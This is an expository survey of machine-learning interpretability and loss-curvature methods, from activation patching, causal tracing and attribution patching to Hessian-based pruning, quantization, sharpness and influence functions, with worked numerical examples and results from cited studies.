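1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one.

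The run with the behaviour of interest is the clean run, and the other is the corrupted run. Suppose the model's score for "Paris" is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run. Then

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75%

Experimenters usually repeat the patched run for every combination of layer and token, so a 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model requires 640 runs.

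*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) used such a sweep to study how four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters process misleading code. The researchers wrote 45 sets of short Python functions. In each set, one version had a comment or name that matched the code, and two had a conflict, such as a comment about even numbers above code for odd ones. All versions of a function had the same number of tokens, so every activation had an exact counterpart to swap with. When asked to predict a function's output, the models often followed the misleading comment or name.

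In the early layers, patches changed the prediction mainly at the altered word or piece of code. In the middle layers, they mattered at a few tokens between the alteration and the last token, and in the late layers, at the last token. The late-layer result follows partly from the architecture, because a transformer computes its next token from the final state at the last position.

Swapping internal states between runs shows which swaps alter the output on the tested prompts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that it does not show that the mechanism found is the only one, or that it works the same way on other prompts. For example, an intervention that makes a model refuse harmful requests may fail on a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals.

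### Testing whether a network follows a program

Patching can also test a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, S is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, S is 9 and the answer is 15. If the experimenter copies the activations that supposedly hold S from the second run into the first, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12, which is the correct sum for neither input.

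Swapping internal states between runs is called an interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines its result as the model's output for one input, with chosen variables set to the values they would have for another. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used interventions and probes on a BERT-based model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The task requires a rule that negation reverses implication, so "a dog" implies "an animal", but "not an animal" implies "not a dog". They concluded that the model had at least partly learned this rule. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) provides a formal framework for using such interventions to compare a small symbolic program with a large network.

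Swapping internal states between runs, known as an interchange intervention, is a stricter test than the probes Hupkes and colleagues used to compare two strategies for arithmetic. Those probes showed that a running total could be read from the hidden state, but an interchange intervention would test whether changing the total changes the answer accordingly.

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so a later version, distributed alignment search, trains a linear change of coordinates to find the part of the activation that behaves like the variable. As with probing, a good fit may then reflect the training rather than the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough non-linear alignment can match a network to any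 program.

### Locating facts and editing them

Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a transformer recalls facts. Their version of patching, causal tracing, adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens in the prompt. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the noise lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores one activation at a time to its original value and records how much of the probability returns.

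The decisive states were at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers' MLPs, the blocks of neurons that follow attention. Meng and colleagues then changed facts stored in the model by editing the weights there. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value. To store a new value v, it adds a simple matrix Δ chosen so that (W + Δ)·k ≈ v. The edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm the tracing results. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) later applied ROME to a state-space model.

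Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this link fact by fact instead of on average. They used 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured two things at each of nine layers: the share of probability that tracing restored, and how well a ROME edit made the model give a new, false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, the two measures should rise together.

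Causal tracing results did not predict editing success. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. One reason is that ROME worked at almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

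Hase and colleagues also redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, with a noisy subject and the true answer as the target. Tracing results were then related to editing success, but choosing an early or middle layer regardless of the tracing result still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. Tracing measures where information about a fact is present during a run, and an edit elsewhere can still override that information.

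### Interactions between mediators

Patching one internal state at a time can miss mediators that affect the output only in combination. Suppose a network's output is the product of two mediators, u × v. Both are 2 in the clean run, so the output is 4, and both are 0 in the corrupted run, so the output is 0. Copying only the clean u into the corrupted run gives 2 × 0 = 0, and copying only the clean v also gives 0. Copying both restores the output to 4.

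The result changes if the experimenter patches in the other direction. Copying the corrupted u into the clean run lowers the output from 4 to 0, and so does copying the corrupted v, much as removing either unit destroyed the whole output in the min(a, b) example. Copying clean values into a corrupted run is called denoising, and copying corrupted values into a clean run is called noising. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the two measure different quantities. Their difference is the interaction between the component and the rest of the network:

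interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted

In the product example, the interaction is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4. For max(u, v), with both values 5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one, it is 5 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −5. A positive interaction means the component depends on the others, and a negative one means the others can replace it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly. Otherwise, it depends on how far the patch moves the component, how far the change of input moves everything else, and how curved the output is between the runs. Prompts that differ only slightly should therefore produce little interaction. They also rank the attention heads in GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising and compare the two rankings.

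| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | a gendered word | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | a more substantial change | 0.513 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | new names, none repeated | 0.509 |

On the last two tasks, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in larger models. Vig and colleagues' attention experiment changed only one pronoun, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues think such small differences between prompts also explain why it showed so little interaction among heads.

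A closer analysis of the name task (Mary and John) used 1,000 prompt pairs. Restoring the strongest name-mover head in the corrupted run (denoising) raised the correct name's score relative to the wrong one's by 2.575. Corrupting the head in the clean run (noising) lowered that relative score by only 0.294, because the interaction was −2.281. The head therefore ranked first by denoising but twelfth by noising.

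Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked among the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising, because their signal has no effect unless other heads use it. Neither direction of patching gives a complete list of important heads.

Groups of heads also interact. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the score by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the score when the circuit was working and pushed the output towards the wrong name when it was not.

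Many tests of patching methods use transformers compiled from small programs, where the right answer is known. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was zero for every component and input pair. A method can therefore do well on these tests and still fail on a trained model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and using it to learn about a component's role.

### Attribution patching and its errors

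Since activation patching needs a separate run for each component, researchers often use a faster approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

estimated effect = gradient × (new activation − old activation)

One backward pass gives the gradients for all components at once. Mozer and Smolensky used essentially the same shortcut in 1989 to estimate the effect of removing a unit.

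The gradient-based estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the patched activation. Suppose the output is 1 − e^(−a), where a is the activation. This curve rises steeply at first and then levels off, and its gradient at 0 is 1. If the patch moves a from 0 to 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 and the true effect is 0.39. If the patch moves a from 0 to 3, the estimate is 3 and the true effect is 0.95.

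Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

corrected effect = g·δ + ½·δ·H·δ

Here δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient, and H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. In the example H is −1, so the corrected estimate for the small patch is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, close to the true 0.39. For the large patch it is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, worse than no correction. Splitting the large patch into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.88. One additional backward pass per step computes H·δ without writing out H.

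Zhang and Wang tested the method on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They compared its estimates with the results of real activation patching on the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
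|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The third row shows the large-patch problem in a real model. The fourth shows that the correction does not always help much, and errors on factual recall stayed above 30% in every model tested. Most of the error came from the layers after the patched component, not from the component itself, so earlier fixes based on a neuron's own curvature did not work. That local curvature was 2 to 66 times smaller than the curvature of the whole network and almost uncorrelated with it.

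Zhang and Wang also use the correction to flag estimates that may be unreliable. They divide its size by the size of the original estimate, and a ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to twelfth. On the name task in GPT-2, correcting only the heads with a ratio of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the compute.

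Even a perfect correction only reproduces the result of activation patching, including any interaction with the rest of the network.

### Patched states that no input produces

A patched activation combines parts of two runs, and the network may never encounter that combination on a real input. Suppose a network's natural states for one class fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single coordinates between enough pairs of states will produce some states outside the natural range, unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinates.

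Intervening on a network's internal states can produce a misleading result. One small network built to show this has three hidden units and chooses class A if their sum is above zero. Each class contains two kinds of input. The experimenter shifts class B states by the average difference between the classes, a common way to test whether a direction represents a category.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
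|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted states switch the answer to A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. The experiment can therefore look like a success even though the network never produces A this way on natural inputs.

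Grant and colleagues tested three common methods in real language models: shifting activations by an average difference, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. With each method, the altered states were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural states were from each other.

That does not make the results wrong. A change that has no effect on later layers doesn't undermine a claim about the network's output, although it could matter for a claim about the layers in between. It is harder to rule out a change that has no effect on the tested prompts but alters the answer on others. In an extended version of the small network, the same shifted state produces A in some contexts and a third class, C, in others where C would not normally appear.

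Giulianelli and colleagues took an early precaution against this kind of problem by checking that their adjustment left the LSTM's other predictions almost unchanged. Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to distributed alignment search to keep altered states close to natural ones with the same variable values. In a simulated task, a version trained on this penalty alone reduced the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, with about the same accuracy (99.9% against 99.7%). In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty also reduced the distance without loss of accuracy. Grant and colleagues have no general test for which of the remaining differences are harmful, since that depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

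## Curvature of the loss: from pruning small networks to sharpness in language models

Zhang and Wang used second derivatives of a network's output with respect to its activations to correct attribution patching. Curvature analysis uses second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, which describe how fast the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Measuring them requires the weights, the gradients and a sample of data.

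Researchers use this curvature in pruning to find weights that a network can do without, and formulas from around 1990 now help compress language models with 175 billion parameters. They have also used it to explain why some trained networks do better than others on new data, on the theory that a flat loss around the trained parameters predicts better performance. Experiments on small image classifiers supported this theory, but it largely failed on modern transformers.

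### The Hessian

For the three taxi rides in the earlier example, the loss is 4.67 × (w − 2)², a parabola with its lowest point at w = 2. Its second derivative is 9.33 everywhere. In other models the second derivative varies from place to place, but a Taylor expansion still approximates the loss near any given w by a parabola:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½·h·δ²

Here δ is the change in w, g is the gradient and h is the second derivative. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so only the last term remains. Moving the taxi parameter from 2 to 2.1 raises the loss by ½ × 9.33 × 0.1², or about 0.047.

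With many parameters, w, δ and g become lists of numbers, and h becomes a matrix, the Hessian:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½·δ·H·δ

The entry in row i and column j shows how the gradient for parameter i changes when parameter j moves. Suppose a network with two weights has reached a minimum, where

H = [[2, 1.9], [1.9, 2]]

The 2s on the diagonal give the curvature when one weight moves alone, and the 1.9s describe how the two weights interact. If both weights rise by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.039. If one rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the loss rises by only 0.001, because their effects nearly cancel. These two directions are the eigenvectors of H, the directions that H scales without turning. The scaling factors, 3.9 and 0.1, are its eigenvalues, and together they form its spectrum. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and it is the most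 common measure of sharpness.

A network with N parameters has a Hessian with N × N entries, or about 6.6 million for a network with 2,578 parameters and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for one with 7 billion.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to shrink a network that read handwritten digits. The obvious rule is to delete the smallest weights, but a small weight can matter a great deal if the loss is steep in its direction. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the loss again would have taken too long, so they predicted the damage from the Taylor expansion, with three simplifying assumptions:

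- training has reached a minimum, so the gradient term is zero;
- the loss is close to quadratic, so higher terms do not matter;
- the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs, so the off-diagonal entries of H do not matter.

Deleting weight k changes it by −w_k. The predicted increase in the loss, which they called the weight's saliency, is then

cost of removing weight k = ½·h_kk·w_k²

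Removing a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 400 raises the loss by an estimated 2, while removing a weight of 1 with a curvature of 2 raises it by an estimated 1. Computing all the diagonal entries of the Hessian takes about as much work as computing the gradient, because second derivatives can be passed backwards through the layers in much the same way.

The digit network had about 100,000 connections, but many shared weights, so it had only 2,578 free parameters. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest ones first, and deleting at random raised it so much that the results did not fit on the same graph. The predicted and actual losses agreed well until Le Cun and colleagues had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%, after which the neglected terms became important. When they retrained the network after deleting, its training and test errors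 stayed almost the same until about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, were gone.

They also used the saliencies to study a network's design. In an earlier version with 10,000 parameters, several large groups of parameters were expendable, and the team removed the second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. Curvature predicts changes in the loss, while users may care more about accuracy.

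### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the assumption about off-diagonal entries. They asked how little the loss would increase when a weight is removed if all the other weights could change to compensate.

In the two-weight example, let both weights be 1. Removing the first one changes it by −1. If the second weight changes by t at the same time, the loss rises by

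½·(2·1 − 2·1.9·t + 2·t²) = 1 − 1.9·t + t²

At t = 0 the damage is 1, as in Optimal Brain Damage. It falls to its minimum, 0.0975, at t = 0.95. Raising the second weight from 1 to 1.95 therefore avoids more than nine-tenths of the damage.

The general problem is to minimise ½·δ·H·δ under the condition that δ_k = −w_k. A Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimising under a condition, gives

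δ = −(w_k / [H⁻¹]_kk) × (column k of H⁻¹)

cost of removing weight k = w_k² / (2·[H⁻¹]_kk)

H⁻¹, the inverse of H, is the matrix that undoes multiplication by H. In the example its diagonal entries are 5.128 and its off-diagonal entries are −4.872. The increase in loss is 1/(2 × 5.128) = 0.0975, and the other weight changes by 4.872/5.128 = 0.95, as before. If H had no off-diagonal entries, [H⁻¹]_kk would equal 1/h_kk and the formula would become the Optimal Brain Damage formula.

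The two formulas can disagree about which weight to delete. Suppose the network has a third weight, also equal to 1, with a curvature of 1 and no interaction with the others. By either formula, deleting it increases the loss by 0.5. Optimal Brain Damage gives an increase of 1 for deleting either of the other two weights, so someone using it would delete the third. Retraining could not recover that loss, because the other weights cannot compensate for the third. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives an increase of only 0.0975 for deleting either of the other two, so someone using it would delete one of them.

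Hassibi and Stork found this kind of mistake in a nine-weight network that computed XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They trained it from several starting points and compared removing one weight by size, by Optimal Brain Damage and by their own formula. Only their formula picked a suitable weight every time. In the case they examined closely, further training could not repair the network after either of the other two methods.

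On three benchmark problems they reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 weights with no loss of accuracy. With some retraining, they also cut a version of NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text, from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. Every Hessian they examined had off-diagonal entries comparable to the diagonal ones. In *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a follow-up on noisy problems, Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993) found that the retraining Optimal Brain Damage requires may worsen performance on new data, perhaps by putting noise back into the network.

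Hassibi and Stork's method requires the inverse of the Hessian. They approximated the Hessian from the gradients of the network's outputs and updated its inverse one training example at a time, which avoids inverting a large matrix directly. They still had to store N × N numbers for a network with N weights, about 31 million for the NETtalk network. Influence functions, the next method, also need the inverse Hessian.

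### Rounding and pruning language models

Storing the inverse Hessian of a language model with 175 billion parameters is out of the question. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, kept the surgeon's formula and changed the loss. They take one layer at a time and measure how far compression moves the layer's output on some sample text, instead of how far it moves the model's training loss. If the layer multiplies its inputs X by a weight matrix W, and Ŵ is the compressed version, the error is

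‖W·X − Ŵ·X‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the old and new outputs. It is exactly quadratic in the weights and equals zero at the original weights, which are therefore a minimum. As Frantar and Alistarh (2023) point out in *SparseGPT*, the remaining assumptions of the 1993 method now hold by construction, and the formula is exact.

The Hessian of this error is 2·X·Xᵀ, where Xᵀ is the transpose of X. It depends only on the layer's inputs, so it is the same for every row of W. For a layer with 12,000 inputs, the Hessian has 144 million entries and fits easily on one GPU.

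GPTQ is a method for quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and so restricts it to a few allowed values (16 for 4 bits). The same formula applies, with the rounding error in place of w_k. If rounding moves the first weight in the example from 1 to 0.8, raising the second by 0.19 makes the loss rise by 0.0039 instead of 0.04. GPTQ then fixes the rounded weight and moves on to the next.

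Running this on large models required substantial changes. An earlier version worked through each row separately, always rounding next the weight that would add the least error, so every row needed its own series of inverse matrices. It took about an hour on an image classifier with 25 million parameters. Frantar and colleagues found that the order makes little difference in large layers, so they round every row in the same order and share one series of inverses. They also changed how they compute the inverses, because numerical errors almost always ruined a few layers in models with more than a few billion parameters. The final version compresses OPT-175B, an open language model with 175 billion parameters, in about four hours on one GPU.

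SparseGPT applies the same method to pruning. The table gives the perplexity of OPT-175B on a standard test text after compression. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The uncompressed model has a perplexity of about 8.3.

| Compression | Simple rule | Surgeon's formula |
|---|---|---|
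| 4 bits per weight | 10.54 (plain rounding) | 8.37 |
| 3 bits per weight | 7,300 (plain rounding) | 8.68 |
| Half the weights removed | 43,000 (smallest first) | 8.21 |

The last figure is slightly better than the original model's, an improvement that Frantar and Alistarh think is specific to this text. Larger models were generally easier to prune. Removing half the weights raised the perplexity of the 125-million-parameter version of OPT from 27.66 to 36.85, but raised that of the 2.7-billion-parameter version only from 12.47 to 13.48.

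Removing the smallest weights had usually worked on small image classifiers, even for up to half of the weights, but on OPT-175B it caused serious damage beyond about 10%. Of the two approaches, only the older, more laborious formula carried over to large language models. Researchers still use GPTQ as a baseline for newer quantization methods, such as the one in *G²PTQ* (2026).

Changing the loss makes saliencies less useful for understanding the model. In the 1990 digit network, they showed which parts of the network mattered for reading digits. The layer-wise version shows only which weights matter for reproducing a layer's output, whether or not the rest of the model depends on that output.

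### Computing curvature without storing the matrix

To study the curvature of the training loss itself, researchers avoid writing out the Hessian and compute its product with a chosen direction v instead:

H·v ≈ (gradient at w + ε·v − gradient at w − ε·v) / (2ε)

where ε is a small number. This takes two gradient evaluations, and the result is a list of N numbers instead of a matrix. Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to compute the product exactly, for the cost of a few backward passes.

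Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by H and rescaling it. The component along the direction of highest curvature grows fastest and soon dominates. In the two-weight example, starting from v = (1, 0), one multiplication gives (2, 1.9), which points almost along (1, 1). The curvature in that direction is 3.898, compared with the true maximum of 3.9. Convergence is this fast only because the two eigenvalues are so far apart. The Lanczos method also multiplies repeatedly, but it uses the whole series of vectors to build a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the extreme ones of H. Repeating it from random starting vectors gives an estimate of the whole spectrum.

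In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) applied this to models split across many GPUs. They used the two-gradient formula, which works on each GPU's share of the parameters separately, because the usual exact routines would force each GPU to collect all the parameters. In a model with 160 million parameters, a few large eigenvalues stood out clearly when the step size ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻² the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

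The largest model they analysed was an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, and theirs was the first spectrum computed at that scale. The spectrum has very large negative eigenvalues, so the loss curves downwards in some directions and the model is not at a minimum for the test text. They ran only ten Lanczos steps on sequences of 64 tokens, did not know what data the model was trained on, and call the result "only indicative". If the result holds up, the first assumption of the 1990 method is false for the overall loss of such a model, at least on similar text.

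Granziol and Juarev also tested the block-diagonal approximation, a common shortcut that keeps the interactions within each layer and ignores those between layers. On much smaller models, they compared the true product H·v with the product from the blocks alone, using random directions v.

| Model | Average relative error | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.31 |
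| DeepSeek coding model, 1.3 billion, after fine-tuning | 1.21 | 0.004 |

A relative error of 1 is as bad as predicting zero. In the second model, the blocks gave essentially no information about the direction of the true product, except in the last layer. Hassibi and Stork had similarly objected to ignoring interactions between single weights.

The block-diagonal shortcut seems to have misled theorists as well. In *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) showed that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue for two-layer linear networks with standardised inputs is the sum of two terms, one for each layer. An earlier analysis had concluded that it is the larger of the two, and Singh and colleagues think the block-diagonal assumption caused the discrepancy.

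GPTQ and SparseGPT also treat layers separately, yet they work well. One reason may be that the test changed all the layers at once, so interactions between them added up. For a change confined to one layer, that layer's block alone gives the exact second-order change in the loss. GPTQ also feeds each layer the outputs of the already compressed layers, so later layers can partly adjust to earlier errors.

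### Flat minima

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces the second use of curvature to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who in 1997 defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They favored flat minima because the weights there can be described in fewer digits. Suppose the loss may rise by no more than 0.01. A weight can then be off by 0.1 if the curvature is 2, but by only 0.01 if the curvature is 200, so stating the weight takes one more decimal digit in the second case. By the minimum description length principle, a model with a shorter description should fit less of the noise in its training data.

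Around 2016, Keskar and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. Their sharpness is essentially the largest rise in the loss within a small distance of the trained parameters, divided by one plus the loss. Near a minimum, it is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) recounts that they found networks trained with fewer examples per update (smaller batches) were flatter and did better on new data.

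### Rescaling the weights

Dinh and colleagues showed that sharpness can change while the network's behaviour stays exactly the same. Take a network with one hidden unit that replaces negative values with zero:

output = w₂ × max(0, w₁·x)

Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Suppose the training set has one example, with x = 1 and a correct output of 1. For positive weights the loss is (w₁·w₂ − 1)², and every pair with w₁·w₂ = 1 is a minimum. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at such a minimum is 2·(w₁² + w₂²). It is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although the two networks compute the same function and so do equally well on new data.

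They proved that the same rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at almost any minimum of such a network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition fails differently. It makes every minimum equally flat, because the curve w₁·w₂ = 1 is infinitely long and the region of low loss around it has infinite volume.

The proof shows that a sharp minimum can generalise well, but training might never produce the rescaled versions. Sharpness could therefore still be related to generalisation among the minima that training reaches. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues found a strong correlation between sharpness and performance across a large set of small image classifiers.

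Kwon and colleagues proposed a fix in 2021 called adaptive sharpness. It lets each weight move in proportion to its size, so a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the example, this means multiplying each entry of H by the sizes of the two weights involved. The result for both networks is [[2, 2], [2, 2]], whose largest eigenvalue is 4.

### Sharpness and generalisation in transformers

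In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested the repaired measure, adaptive sharpness, on newer models. They first checked that it still works for transformers, where query weights can grow while key weights shrink by the same factor. This rescaling does not change adaptive sharpness. They also compared only models with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training images, so that differences between loss surfaces would not confound the results.

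In one experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared sharpness with test error in 56 transformers that other researchers had trained from scratch to classify photographs, with different amounts of regularisation and data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). They calculated a rank correlation over every pair of models, which is 1 if the sharper model always has the higher test error, −1 if it never does, and 0 if it does half the time. The correlation was close to zero or negative.

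They found no reliable relationship in the other settings either, which included fine-tuned language and image models. Sharpness tended to follow training choices such as the learning rate, which helped or hurt performance depending on the setup. On test data that differed from the training data, sharper models often did better, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Rescaling cannot explain these failures because it does not affect the measure they used.

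Their analysis of a simple model suggests that the right measure of sharpness depends heavily on the data. Singh and colleagues reach a related conclusion for linear networks with squared error. In their formula, the solution becomes sharper as the largest class's share of the training examples grows, although such a dataset should, if anything, be easier to learn. The prediction failed when they used raw images instead of standardised inputs, so it describes one influence on sharpness rather than a general law.

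The idea that flat minima improve performance still has practical support. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that finds the nearby parameters with the highest loss and then lowers the loss there, has improved test accuracy in many applications. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for a direction that leads to flatter minima, though only for networks with a single hidden layer. But a training method that produces flat minima may help for other reasons, so its success is weak evidence that flatness itself improves performance.

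### The edge of stability

Curvature has been a more reliable guide to training than to performance on new data. On a parabola with second derivative h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − η·h. If η is greater than 2/h, the step overshoots the minimum and ends further away than it started. For the taxi model, that limit is 2/9.33, or about 0.214. With η = 0.25, a step from w = 1 lands at 3.33, and the loss rises from 4.67 to 8.30.

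On a parabola, further steps would make the loss grow without limit. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that neural networks behave differently. When they trained networks at a constant learning rate η, sharpness kept rising until it reached about 2/η, then hovered there as training continued, a regime they called the edge of stability. With a learning rate of 0.01, sharpness would settle near 200. This may partly explain why Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness tracked the learning rate, although their models used more complicated training procedures.

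Checking this in large models was difficult. Power iteration and Lanczos can take hundreds of steps, and some of the fast attention code in modern training software cannot compute second derivatives. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, therefore turned the stability limit around. They take the update that training is about to make and look for the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which it would raise the loss. Critical sharpness is then

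λ_c = 2/η_c

For the taxi model, η_c is 0.214 and λ_c is 9.33, which is exactly the second derivative. To find η_c, the method doubles or halves a trial learning rate until it has bracketed η_c, then repeatedly halves the range. This takes five or six forward passes and no second derivatives.

Critical sharpness measures curvature along the update, while the largest eigenvalue measures curvature in the direction where it is greatest. In the two-weight example, critical sharpness is 0.1 for a gradient along (1, −1) and 2 for a gradient along (1, 0), although the largest eigenvalue is 3.9 in both cases. By the standard used here, critical sharpness is a new measurement rather than a faster version of the old one. In small networks trained on all their data at every step, the largest eigenvalue rose gradually, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to the stability limit.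 But in small GPT-style transformers, the two followed similar trends throughout training.

Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in saved copies of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, from different points in its training on 4 trillion tokens. Critical sharpness fell quickly at first and then rose for the rest of training. The rise was expected because the learning rate, η, was falling, which raised the stability limit, 2/η. Most earlier studies of sharpness had used networks of around 10 million parameters.

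They also used the measure to decide how much general text to mix into later training on mathematics, so that the model would not lose its earlier abilities. For each mixture, they measured how far the model could move along the new update before its loss on other kinds of text and tasks began to rise. A mixture of about 70% general text allowed the largest learning rate without raising any of these losses. When they trained the model on different mixtures, about 60% general text gave the best compromise between a mathematics test and a general-knowledge test. The comparison covered one model and one pair of tests, but the prediction needed no extra training runs.

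## Influence functions: from robust statistics to tracing training data

Hassibi and Stork used the inverse Hessian to work out how a network's other weights should move when they deleted one weight. Influence functions use the same matrix to estimate how all the weights would move if one training example had been missing. Leave-one-out retraining measures this directly by training again without the example and comparing the two models. Doing this for every example in a dataset of a million takes a million training runs, so researchers want a formula instead. The formula requires the weights, the gradients and the training data, or at least the part the experimenter wants to search.

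### One observation and one estimate

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. Frank Hampel described the "influence curve" in 1974, and R. Dennis Cook published a way to detect influential observations in linear regression in 1977. Both studied how far a single observation moves an estimate.

The sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 has a mean of 4. Without the 10 the mean is 2.5, so removing that observation changes the mean by −1.5. To estimate the change without recomputing the mean, give the 10 a small extra weight ε. The weighted mean is then

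mean(ε) = (4 + 10·ε) / (1 + ε)

At ε = 0 the slope of this curve is 10 − 4 = 6. Each of the five observations starts with a weight of 1/5, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/5, and the slope gives an estimated change of 6 × (−1/5) = −1.2. The true change is −1.5, and the estimate differs because the curve bends between 0 and −1/5. The size of the true change is the removed observation's distance from the mean divided by n − 1, while the approximation divides by n, so the error shrinks as the sample grows. With 1,000 observations it is 0.1%.

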